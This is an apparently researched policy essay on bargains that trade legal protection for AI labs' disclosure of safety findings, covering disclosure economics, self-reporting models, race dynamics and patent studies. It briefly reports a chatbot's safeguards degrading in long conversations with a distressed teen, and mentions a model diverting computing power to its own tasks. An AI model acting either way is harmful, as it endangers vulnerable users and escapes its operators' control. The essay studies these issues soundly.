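# Trading legal protection for disclosure of AI safety findings

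## What AI labs know, why they withhold it, and what could be offered for it

AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, learn things about those systems that outsiders cannot easily find out. They see how a model fails, work out how to test for the failure, and sometimes find a way to reduce it. In a disclosure bargain, a company reveals information it could have kept secret and receives a legal or commercial benefit in return. With a patent, for example, an inventor publishes how an invention works, and the state bars competitors from using it for some years. Researchers and some legislators have proposed similar bargains for AI safety, often with relief from lawsuits as the benefit.

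OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example of such a finding, reporting that the safeguards for people in distress in its chatbot, ChatGPT, work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against OpenAI's safeguards. Knowing this, parents and clinicians can treat very long conversations as a warning sign. Other chatbot makers can test their own models over hundreds of messages instead of one or two, and a regulator can ask all of them for the results.

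OpenAI had less to gain. It published the post on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued it in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Raine was 16 and had died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A spokesperson repeated the finding to reporters the next day, which led to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The Raines' lawyers, led by Jay Edelson, alleged in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had acknowledged the safety problems only after the family sued. They agreed that long conversations were an issue, but called the explanation a distraction from OpenAI's decision to drop an earlier rule requiring the model to refuse any discussion of self-harm.

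The post cannot have caused the suit, since both appeared on the same day and the family already had the chat logs. Still, a company lawyer who saw what happened to the admission might be slower to approve another one.

### Kinds of finding and audiences

The term "safety finding" covers incidents or failures, evaluation results or methods, and techniques that make models safer. Incidents include near misses, which caused no harm but easily could have. OpenAI's post included all three types of finding. Besides the failure in long conversations, it gave an evaluation result: the newer GPT-5 model had cut "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. The post did not explain how OpenAI had measured this. It also named a technique, "safe completions", which trains a model to help as far as it can within safety limits. In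 May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further updates to detect signs of risk that build up over time.

Labs have different reasons for withholding failures, techniques and test methods. A failure is embarrassing and may be used as evidence in court, while a technique is an asset that rivals would like to have. Test methods are harder to classify, because publishing one lets outsiders compare companies, which benefits whichever company does well. An offer that persuades a lab to report a failure may therefore not persuade it to share a technique.

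The downside of disclosure also depends on whether the audience is the public, a regulator or other labs. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues for informing the public. It contends that labs which develop powerful models in secret impose risks on people without their knowledge or consent, and that testing behind closed doors by a few chosen organizations gives up the benefits of openness. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) leaned toward giving different recipients different levels of detail. They would share general insights widely and reserve detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies.

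Labs can also talk to one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a participant in the research training program MATS, describes an agreement that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed through this body in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. From public information, the author could not find a commitment to share remedies or tell how binding the agreement was.

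### Why labs keep findings to themselves

Of the reasons labs withhold safety findings, most proposals address the risk of lawsuits. Tort liability is the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, and courts enforce it through civil suits. One common ground for such a suit is negligence, which means the defendant harmed someone by failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* lists negligence, defective design and missing warnings among the grounds in the Raine case. A company's own statement can help a plaintiff with each of these, most directly where the plaintiff has to show that the company knew of a danger. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another suit over GPT-4o, quotes OpenAI's description of the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous"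 and introduces it with "OpenAI later admitted".

Governments also sue AI labs. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's advertising of ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy with a series of deaths and other harms. It brings claims under consumer protection and public nuisance law and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A lab's internal findings would be valuable to the state in such a case because they could show that the company doubted its own assurances.

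Fear of liability may also affect the investigation itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies and insurers worried about liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, and applying it to AI is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

Silence has legal risks too, because a company that knew of a danger and gave no warning is in a worse position once the knowledge comes out. A lab therefore has to consider the detection probability, the chance that a concealed incident comes to light anyway. That chance varies a great deal. Users keep copies of their conversations, as Adam Raine's parents discovered, but nobody outside the lab has a copy of a bad test result on an unreleased model.

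Apart from any legal penalty, disclosure can hurt a company's position with rivals, customers or investors. Much of what a lab knows about safety may qualify as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls the deliberate withholding of important safety work for commercial reasons "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. Business customers pay for reliability, so a lab may want to be the only one that can supply it. A lab that expects stricter laws may withhold its methods so that it can comply sooner than its rivals. It might even hide a technique that works but is too expensive to run, to avoid criticism for not using it.

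The post's best evidence that companies behave this way comes from self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive edge. For AI labs, the post relies on a Financial Times report from the same month that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One reader raised the good objection that customers care whether a product works for them, but won't pay much extra for a vendor that reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because that risk falls on everyone. Labs would then have a reason to hoard what makes products reliable, but little commercial reason to hoard work on catastrophic risk. The author replied that the two are hard to separate, since a model that diverts computing power to its own tasks is both a warning sign for safety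 researchers and an expense for the customer.

Pressure to protect a lab's reputation comes partly from the press and partly from inside the company. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to extreme risks, while Leo Gao, then a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its work on such risks. Reputation also matters to investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that when Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, filed to sell shares in October 2026, it gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors. These included safety incidents and the damage they could do to its reputation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing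 warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, noted that the company also thought its public stance on safety might itself lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Securities law thus already makes a company describe in general terms what could go wrong, which is much less specific than publishing a particular test result.

Some secrecy protects the public. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards helps attackers for as long as the model is in service, and some safety research also makes models more capable. These risks are stronger reasons to limit who sees the findings than to withhold them from everyone, since a lab can often give a regulator or another lab details that it should not post online.

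The last reason, which may be the most important, is that writing up research takes time and much safety work consists of small improvements to known methods that nobody thinks are worth a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* holds that these two causes "likely explain the bulk" of unpublished safety research. A senior Anthropic researcher told its author that staff were generally free to publish but weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from a handful of conversations. The author was confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why. If the author's guess is right, relief from liability would not lead labs to publish most of their unpublished techniques, because fear of liability is not why they are unpublished. It could still matter a good deal for the disclosure of incidents. Some findings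 also cannot be disclosed because the research has not been done. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate AI papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation.

### What a government could offer

A safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces legal liability for those who meet stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version in which a company can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Participants in the risk-modeling workshop also suggested safe harbors, hoping they would bring risks to light while there was still time to act.

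Evidentiary privilege is narrower than a safe harbor. It keeps opponents from using a report against its author in court, but they can still prove the underlying facts by other means. If OpenAI's post had carried such a privilege, the Raines' lawyers could not have used it against the company, but they could still have shown a jury the chat logs. A safe harbor might have ended part of their case. The two protections differ less when the only evidence is inside the lab. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that people harmed by an AI system often struggle to prove that it caused the harm, or even to recognize it. Being free to prove the facts by other means helps them only if a court can make the lab hand over its original records.

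Exclusivity is a time-limited right to keep competitors out of a market. It compensates a lab for the competitive advantage it loses by disclosing, which relief from lawsuits does not, so it suits disclosures of techniques better than disclosures of incidents. But a safety technique does the most good when every lab uses it, and exclusivity rewards the inventor by stopping other labs from using it. A government could avoid this problem by attaching the exclusive right to something other than the technique.

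Regulatory credit means a benefit from a regulator other than money or immunity, such as faster review or fewer inspections. It is worth at most as much as the burden it removes, so it requires a regulator that reviews or inspects. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for India, combines several of these incentives. Telecom companies would be required to report high-risk incidents. To encourage fuller reports from them, and voluntary reports from equipment makers and others, the regulator could offer protection from liability for good-faith reporting, easier compliance and access to anonymized lessons from the whole industry. These incentives don't compensate for the time it takes to write up research. The post on closed-door research suggests addressing that with tax breaks and quicker, less polished formats.

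Not everyone thinks labs should get such protection. Few commenters to NTIA discussed safe harbors, and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have one for harms connected with their systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favors disclosure mandates and easy, anonymous reporting, and warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard. The objection behind both is that the government trades away legal claims that belong to the people the product has hurt.

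### Protection for outside researchers

"Safe harbor" has a second meaning in AI policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to protect independent researchers who probe released models for flaws. The companies' terms of service forbid much of this testing, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. The paper proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research or suspend the accounts of those who do it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses the term in the same sense, for people who report vulnerabilities responsibly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends safe harbors for third-party evaluators but treats the reporting of harmful events separately.

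Under that proposal, the company gives up a power over the researcher, and nobody injured by the product loses a claim. That is probably why the proposal has been better received, with a number of commenters to NTIA supporting it. It also produces different knowledge, because outsiders can test a released model to find out what it does but cannot see a lab's internal incidents, unreleased models or unpublished techniques. A government could adopt either kind of protection without the other.

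### Four questions for any bargain

Proposals differ in what the company discloses, to whom, what protection it gets in return, and who checks that the disclosure is true and complete. OpenAI's post of August 2025 is a useful baseline because OpenAI told the public about a failure and got no legal protection in return. Nobody checked the disclosure, and the post omitted how often the safeguards failed and after how many messages.

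The last question matters more once protection is offered, because a company then has a reason to disclose just enough to qualify. The Future Society, writing to NTIA, used the term "liability-washing" for companies that commission outside audits to escape liability. An auditor can reduce this risk if it has access to the lab's records and something to lose by being wrong. NTIA left open whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits.

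Nobody has yet tried such a bargain for AI at scale, so the evidence is indirect. Economic models and laboratory experiments can isolate what makes people reveal bad news, but in settings much simpler than a company. Research on patents and drug exclusivity covers real firms and large commercial rewards, though those firms mostly disclose inventions and seldom failures. Drug trial registries test the main alternative, which is to order companies to publish without offering them anything. Protected reporting in aviation and medicine has run long enough to show whether people send in more reports, but it is harder to tell whether accidents fall as a result. Environmental, antitrust and cyber law come closest to the AI proposals in one respect: a company decides whether to confess to an authority that might have caught it anyway. The labs' own record up to December 2026 shows how much comes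 out without a bargain. The texts of bills and proposals show only what their drafters would offer and what they would want in return.

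## Economic theory and laboratory experiments on revealing bad news

Around 1980, economists showed that under certain conditions companies will reveal everything they know about a product, including bad news, without any reward, because customers assume the worst about a company that keeps quiet. If those conditions held for AI labs, governments would not need to offer legal protection in exchange for disclosure. Much of the later theory explains why the conditions often don't hold.

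### Why silence can give bad news away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose every AI lab has tested its model and knows whether its safety grade is high, medium or low. The three grades are equally common. Customers who knew the grade would pay $100 a month for a high-grade model, $50 for a medium one and $30 for a low one. A lab can publish its grade or keep quiet, but cannot lie.

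If no lab published, customers would pay the average, $60. A lab with a high grade could charge $100 by publishing, so it would publish. Customers would then know that a quiet lab had a medium or low grade, and would pay it only $40. A medium-grade lab would then publish too, since it could charge $50. Only low-grade labs would stay quiet, and customers, able to infer their grade, would pay them $30, the same as if they had published.

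Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that a salesman with any number of facts about a product gains nothing by concealing them from buyers who reason correctly. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals facts only if buyers will then value the product at least as highly. Write θ for the product's quality, x for the facts and r(x) for what he reports. Then E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x, where the left side is the quality buyers would expect if they knew all the facts and the right side is the quality they expect from the report. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so the two sides have the same mean. Since the right side is never lower, the two must be equal. Milgrom called the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

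The proof requires demanding conditions. Communication must cost nothing, and buyers must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding information. Milgrom pointed out that the second condition amounts to letting buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the least favorable one he reported. Customers might reasonably read a lab's list of benchmark scores the same way.

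### When silence is ambiguous

A lab may publish nothing because it never ran the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility can stop the unravelling. Suppose half the labs have no grade, and customers cannot tell which ones. An untested model is worth $60 on average. High-grade labs still publish, but the quiet group now includes untested, medium-grade and low-grade labs, and customers pay $52 for any of their models. Neither a medium-grade nor a low-grade lab gains by publishing. The low-grade lab receives $22 more than its model is worth, while each untested lab receives $8 less. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe companies in the low-grade lab's position as riding on the coattails of those that do not know their own risk.

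If customers know that 90% of labs have tested, they pay a lab that publishes nothing only $37.50, so the medium-grade labs publish again. Silence is stronger evidence of bad results when outsiders are more confident that a lab has tested. A regulator could therefore encourage disclosure without offering a reward, by requiring labs to run a particular test or state whether they have run it. This is harder with incidents, because outsiders can't tell a lab that has had none from a lab that has hidden one.

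Robert Verrecchia identified a different obstacle in 1983, the competitive cost of disclosure. Suppose again that every lab has tested, but that publishing costs a lab $25 per customer because rivals learn from the details. A high-grade lab still publishes and keeps $75. A medium-grade lab would keep only $25, which is less than the $30 that even the most suspicious customers would pay a lab that stays quiet, so it stays quiet too, as the low-grade labs do. Customers know that every lab has a grade but cannot tell medium from low, so they pay both $40.

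The threat of lawsuits can also change what silence means. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modeled a company whose value changes over time and which risks litigation if it withholds bad news. That risk crowds out disclosures of good news, presumably because silence itself becomes reassuring. They still concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to get more information disclosed. A safe harbor that weakened the penalty for concealment as well as the penalty for the incident would work against that increase in disclosure.

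### Do people distrust silence enough?

Unravelling also requires an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a simple game. Senders chose whether to reveal private information, and receivers then had to act whether or not it had been revealed. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs so they could compare them with the participants' actions.

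Contrary to the theory, senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they thought receivers would act, and on average they were right in expecting to gain by withholding. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. In the three-grade example, medium-grade labs would also stop publishing if customers valued a quiet lab's model at just over $50 instead of $30.

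In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of consumers who always buy as if the product were very safe raises profits on safer and less safe products alike and reduces the incentive to disclose. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means.

The qualification about feedback matters for AI because an experimenter can show receivers after every round what silent senders were hiding, while the public may not learn what a lab withheld until years later, if ever. Regulators, insurers and large business customers see more cases than ordinary users, so they should be harder to fool, though the experiment supports this only indirectly.

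### The incentive not to look

A government that cannot rely on voluntary disclosure might require it, but Polinsky and Shavell explain that a company has less reason to look for harms if it must publish whatever it finds. In their model, a company can pay for a test that shows how much harm to expect from its product, and consumers adjust what they will pay based on what they know or suspect. They use the model to compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure.

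The three-grade example gives the same result. Under a duty to disclose, customers know that a lab reporting no result has not tested, so they pay it $60. Testing would bring in $100, $50 or $30, which is also $60 on average, so a lab has no reason to pay for the test. Without the duty, and with half the labs testing, customers pay $52 to any lab that reports no result. A lab that tests gets $100 for a high grade and otherwise hides the result and gets $52, for an average of $68. An untested lab gets $52, so the test is worth $16 per customer. Half of that comes from being able to hide a bad result, and the other half from customers paying untested labs less because they might be hiding one.

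In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test has some value to a company under a duty to disclose, because the company can set a better price once it knows the risk, but less value than under voluntary disclosure. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under a duty to disclose is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society, so companies test too little.

Either a duty to disclose or freedom to keep quiet can be better for society, both when companies face no liability and when they are liable for negligence. A duty gives consumers everything that companies know, but companies learn more when they are free to keep quiet. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. The disclosure rule then makes no difference in the basic model, because consumers expect full compensation and so the risk does not affect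 what they buy. This result is hard to apply to AI, since money does not fully compensate for a death and a large enough catastrophe would exceed any lab's assets.

The argument is weaker for AI safety findings than it first appears. In this model, society gains from voluntary disclosure because companies test more often and publish the favorable results. They still hide the unfavorable results, which are the ones an AI regulator most needs. The model also gives a company no way to make its product safer after a worrying test. A lab that tests to fix problems has a reason to test under either rule. The concern applies best to investigations that mainly establish what a company knew, such as a forensic review after an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that when companies keep such reviews secret, the rest of the industry cannot learn from them.

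Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would have no such drawback if the government could also require the right tests. Regulators rarely know enough to do that. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Similarly, if a rule had required chatbot companies to test single answers, those tests would not have revealed the failure OpenAI reported in 2025, which occurred in long conversations.

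A disclosure bargain might avoid the problem, because labs should be more willing to look for bad results if reporting them carries less legal risk. This prediction follows from Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, although they did not model such a bargain.

### Lower penalties for those who confess

The theory closest to a liability bargain comes from the study of law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends the standard model, in which the authorities catch only some offenders, by letting offenders report themselves.

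Suppose the fine for a violation is $100 million and the authorities detect 30% of violations. A company that conceals a violation then pays $30 million on average, so the authorities can offer a fine of $30 million, or slightly less, to any company that confesses. Companies accept, and they have about the same reason to avoid violations as before because a violation still costs them about as much. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authorities save money because they do not have to track down companies that confess, and that those companies know what they will pay instead of risking the full fine.

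The authorities must keep looking for companies that stay quiet. Without a real chance of detection, a company would do better to stay silent than to confess and pay even a small fine. Field evidence from environmental enforcement suggests that inspections do prompt companies to confess.

Fines go to the state, but damages go to the people the product harmed. If a lab reported every incident and paid 30% of the damages, each of those people would get 30% of what they were owed. If it concealed the incidents, 30% of them would get the full amount and the rest would get nothing. The total is the same, but reporting helps people who would never have discovered what caused their injury. Someone who already has the evidence, as Adam Raine's parents did with his chat logs, would lose most of the value of a strong claim.

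### A worked example

AI labs also face a competitive cost, which can be added to the same calculation. Let D be a lab's liability if a concealed incident comes to light, and q the detection probability. A lab that reports the incident pays a share s of D plus a competitive cost K. It reports only if

sD + K < qD, or equivalently s < q − K/D.

If D = $100 million, q = 0.3 and K = $10 million, concealment costs the lab $30 million on average. Reporting costs $10 million before any damages, so the lab will report only if its share of the damages is below $20 million. Protection must therefore remove more than 80% of the liability. The people harmed then receive about $20 million, instead of the expected $30 million in Kaplow and Shavell's simple case, so in effect they cover the lab's competitive cost.

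At K = $40 million, no discount is enough, because reporting costs the lab more than concealment even with full immunity. The government could pay the lab more than $10 million or raise the detection probability, q, above 0.4. At q = 0.5, for example, the lab would report if it had to pay less than 10% of the damages. An extra penalty for concealment would also work, but it would be closer to compelling disclosure than bargaining for it.

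A discount larger than disclosure requires weakens the lab's incentive to prevent incidents. In the example with K = $10 million, suppose the lab can spend $2 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. If the lab pays just under 20% of the damages, an incident costs it about $30 million, so the precaution saves an expected $3 million and is worth buying. Under full immunity, an incident costs the lab only the $10 million in competitive harm, so the precaution saves an expected $1 million and the lab skips it. The lab reports its incidents in both cases, but they are twice as likely under full immunity.

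*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models companies that sell AI systems and finds a related result: a mandatory reporting channel makes a vendor put more effort into reducing harm. The direct effect depends on the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the scale of the enforcement that follows. A reporting duty with a narrow scope or weak enforcement therefore adds little effort. Immunity for reported incidents would reduce enforcement, and so would also reduce the extra effort.

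The formula also shows which findings a lab will not disclose in return for relief from liability. A near miss usually creates no claim for damages, so D is close to zero and a discount on it is worth almost nothing, while the lab still bears K. The same is true of most safety techniques and many evaluation results. Evidentiary privilege could help if a lab fears that its report of a near miss will later serve as proof that it knew of a danger. Otherwise the government has to compensate the lab for K, through money or exclusive rights like those patents grant, or reduce K by keeping the report confidential.

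### What rivals learn from a warning

The size of K depends partly on what competitors infer from a disclosure. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning lets others take precautions, such as patching vulnerable software, which lowers the risk of an accident. But more advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so a rival also takes the warning as a sign that the lab is ahead. The rival may then start its next training run sooner, which raises the risk.

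Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

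In the model, labs with a valuable lead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often than other labs do. A reward for reporting leads some of them to issue warnings. The rival then has more reason to treat a warning as a sign of progress, so it accelerates more often, until enough of the advanced labs withhold warnings again. Overall, both warnings and racing increase. Ding counts safe harbors among the rewards that can have this effect.

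Ding illustrates the model with chosen values. The table gives the results for different rewards, in the model's own units.

| Reward for reporting | Chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

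In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no reward for them. The lab itself would suffer from an accident and from being chased, so it warns others only when the precautions are worth more than the added danger. A modest reward makes everyone safer, but a large one makes accidents more likely than if labs had no way to warn anyone.

The last row of the table, which has the most practical interest, adds a channel through which a lab can tell defenders without telling its rival. Although Ding assumes that a confidential report leads to weaker precautions than a public one, the reward and the private channel together reduce risk more than six times as much as the same reward with public warnings alone. Some advanced labs use the private channel, and those that warn publicly provoke less racing.

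The values are illustrative and the sizes mean little, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on the rival believing it can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival. The confidential channel also works this well only if nothing leaks.

Some experimental evidence supports Ding's assumption that a competitor that learns it is behind may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, with the unsafe option offering speed and a chance to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Because the experiment was about racing, it does not support the other links in Ding's argument.

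In other models, openness can slow a race. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more companies enter the race. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

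*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that profit-seeking companies may pause together without government help when their capabilities are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. Faster safety progress makes a joint pause more likely. Hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain, according to a summary of Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

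These results are compatible with Ding's because the rival learns something different in each case. A warning that hints at a lead encourages the rival to pursue it, but the rival may hold back if it sees proof that the lab is doing so. K could even be negative for disclosing such proof, in which case the lab would need no reward. Sharing a safety technique might also help a joint pause if it speeds up safety research as a whole.

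### The unknown sizes of q and K

Theory gives the condition for reporting but not the numbers needed to apply it. The detection probability is especially hard to estimate because nobody can count the incidents that stay concealed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the steps between a harm and its appearance in a public database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognize it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The report then has to be found for the database and judged to be within its scope. If 80% of the remaining incidents passed each of these six steps, only about 26% would appear in the database. In a lawsuit, the injured person also has to prove the case.

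Under this framework, sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English-speaking consumers should surface most often, and slow or diffuse harm to marginalized people in unregulated fields least often, so no single value of q fits all incidents. A lab with a low competitive cost would report in return for a small discount when q is close to one, as it may be for a death with surviving chat logs, but even full immunity would not be enough when q is close to zero.

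K also varies from lab to lab, and each lab knows its own K better than the government does and has a reason to exaggerate it when asking for protection. Suppose that D is $100 million and q is 0.3 for two labs, one with no competitive cost and the other with a competitive cost of $20 million. The first would report if it had to pay less than 30% of the damages, and the second only if it had to pay less than 10%. A rule generous enough for both would cut the first lab's expected cost of an incident from $30 million to under $10 million, which would remove most of its legal incentive to prevent one.

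Better data would require access to information that labs now keep private. Ding suggests pairing voluntary public warnings with mandatory, confidential logs of evaluations, held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator. The logs would show which findings labs chose not to publish. Labs would also have to assume a higher chance of detection, knowing that an outsider held the logs.

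## Studies of patents, drug exclusivity and fast-track vouchers

Labs keep some findings secret for commercial advantage. The most familiar reward a government can offer for disclosing them is a patent, which gives the inventor exclusive rights for about twenty years. *The Second Patent Bargain* (Morten, 2026) explains that the US Supreme Court has long justified patents as a bargain with the public.

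### What companies choose to patent

A company has the most reason to decline the bargain when its secret is safe. Suppose a lab expects rivals to need three years to find a way around a patent on its new training method. The lab gains from a patent if rivals could otherwise copy the method within a year by studying its product, but it does better to keep the method secret if copying would take them ten years. The government then grants exclusive rights over methods that would soon have become known anyway, while the methods that are hardest to copy stay secret.

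Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, considers this the most compelling criticism of the idea that patents are granted in exchange for disclosure. The legal scholar Jeanne Fromer replies that information a specialist could extract from a product is not widely available, and that the product often takes years to go on sale, if it ever does. Alan Devlin, otherwise a critic of the idea, grants that taking a rival's product apart wastes money and that whoever does it may keep the results private.

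Ouellette finds that patents improve access to information, but agrees with the critics that disclosure alone would not justify the patent system. Patents also have to encourage invention. A bargain over safety findings that labs already hold offers that second benefit only to the extent that the prospect of a reward leads labs to do more safety research.

### How much readers learn from patents

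Critics also doubt that patents teach much. In October 2010, Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers, most of them academics who cared more about journal articles than patents. About 64% had read patents, and 30% of the whole group had found useful technical information in one. Only 38% of the patent readers thought the inventions they read about were reproducible. Ouellette also examined patents on carbon nanotube devices and found that they contained useful details the journals lacked, but left out some that a reader would need to repeat the work without significant effort.

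US law allows some of these gaps. An inventor can get a patent without building or testing the invention. Inventors must still describe the best way they know of carrying it out, but since 2011 courts cannot invalidate a patent for failure to do so. A lab could therefore patent a safety technique it had never shown to work or, at little risk, leave out the settings that work best.

Some companies have told their engineers not to read patents, because a court can triple the damages for knowingly infringing one. Ouellette's respondents were not avoiding patents for that reason. Habits do seem to affect how much people use patents, though. In a survey of manufacturers that Ouellette reviews, 49% of American research managers and 85% of Japanese ones rated patents as a moderately or very important source for a recent project. A later survey found some evidence that inventors in the two countries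 read the same literature, so the Japanese managers probably did not just have better patents to read.

### Measuring the effect of disclosure

Exclusive rights and disclosure usually come together, so the effect of disclosure alone is hard to measure. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, separated the two by studying patent libraries. Before the internet, inventors outside Washington could consult the full range of US patents only at these designated libraries. There were 20 in 1975, and the patent office expanded the network until every state had one in 1997. A new library gave nearby inventors easier access to patents without changing anyone's exclusive rights.

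The researchers compared patenting within 15 miles of each new patent library with patenting around libraries in the same state that held other government documents. Patenting near the new libraries rose by 8% to 20% relative to the comparison areas. The preferred estimate, 18%, is about 3.2 extra patents a year per 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles and strongest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found patents especially informative. Most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but not to US patents as a whole, which suggests that local inventors were picking up ideas from elsewhere.

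Libraries had to apply to join the program, so they might have joined just before local patenting would have grown anyway. That would explain the result only if librarians or officials had predicted the right year and the growth had come in the fields where patents are most informative.

A change in the law gives similar evidence for the whole country. The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. In 2000, under the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999, it began to publish most applications 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares each of 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 with its "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which already published applications at 18 months.

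After the change, later patents cited the US applications 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first few citations came 25% to 29% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests inventors were wasting less effort on work someone else had already done. Companies whose applications came out about 16 months earlier than others' raised their research spending by 4%, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change because they feared it would harm inventors.

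Applicants could avoid early publication if they gave up patent protection abroad. The effects on citations were largest in the fields where applicants most often opted out, probably because applicants there had kept the most information secret. A voluntary bargain is likely to have the same weakness, since the labs most inclined to refuse it may hold the findings others would learn most from.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the opposite change. During the Second World War the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, so inventions from early in the war usually stayed secret for much longer than those from 1945. Gross compared each group with other patents of the same type and year.

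Across all the secret patents, longer secrecy made no detectable difference to whether later patents cited them. But among companies without government war research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had stayed secret longer. Inventors built less on the long-secret patents in the first few years, and the gap then mostly faded. Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960.

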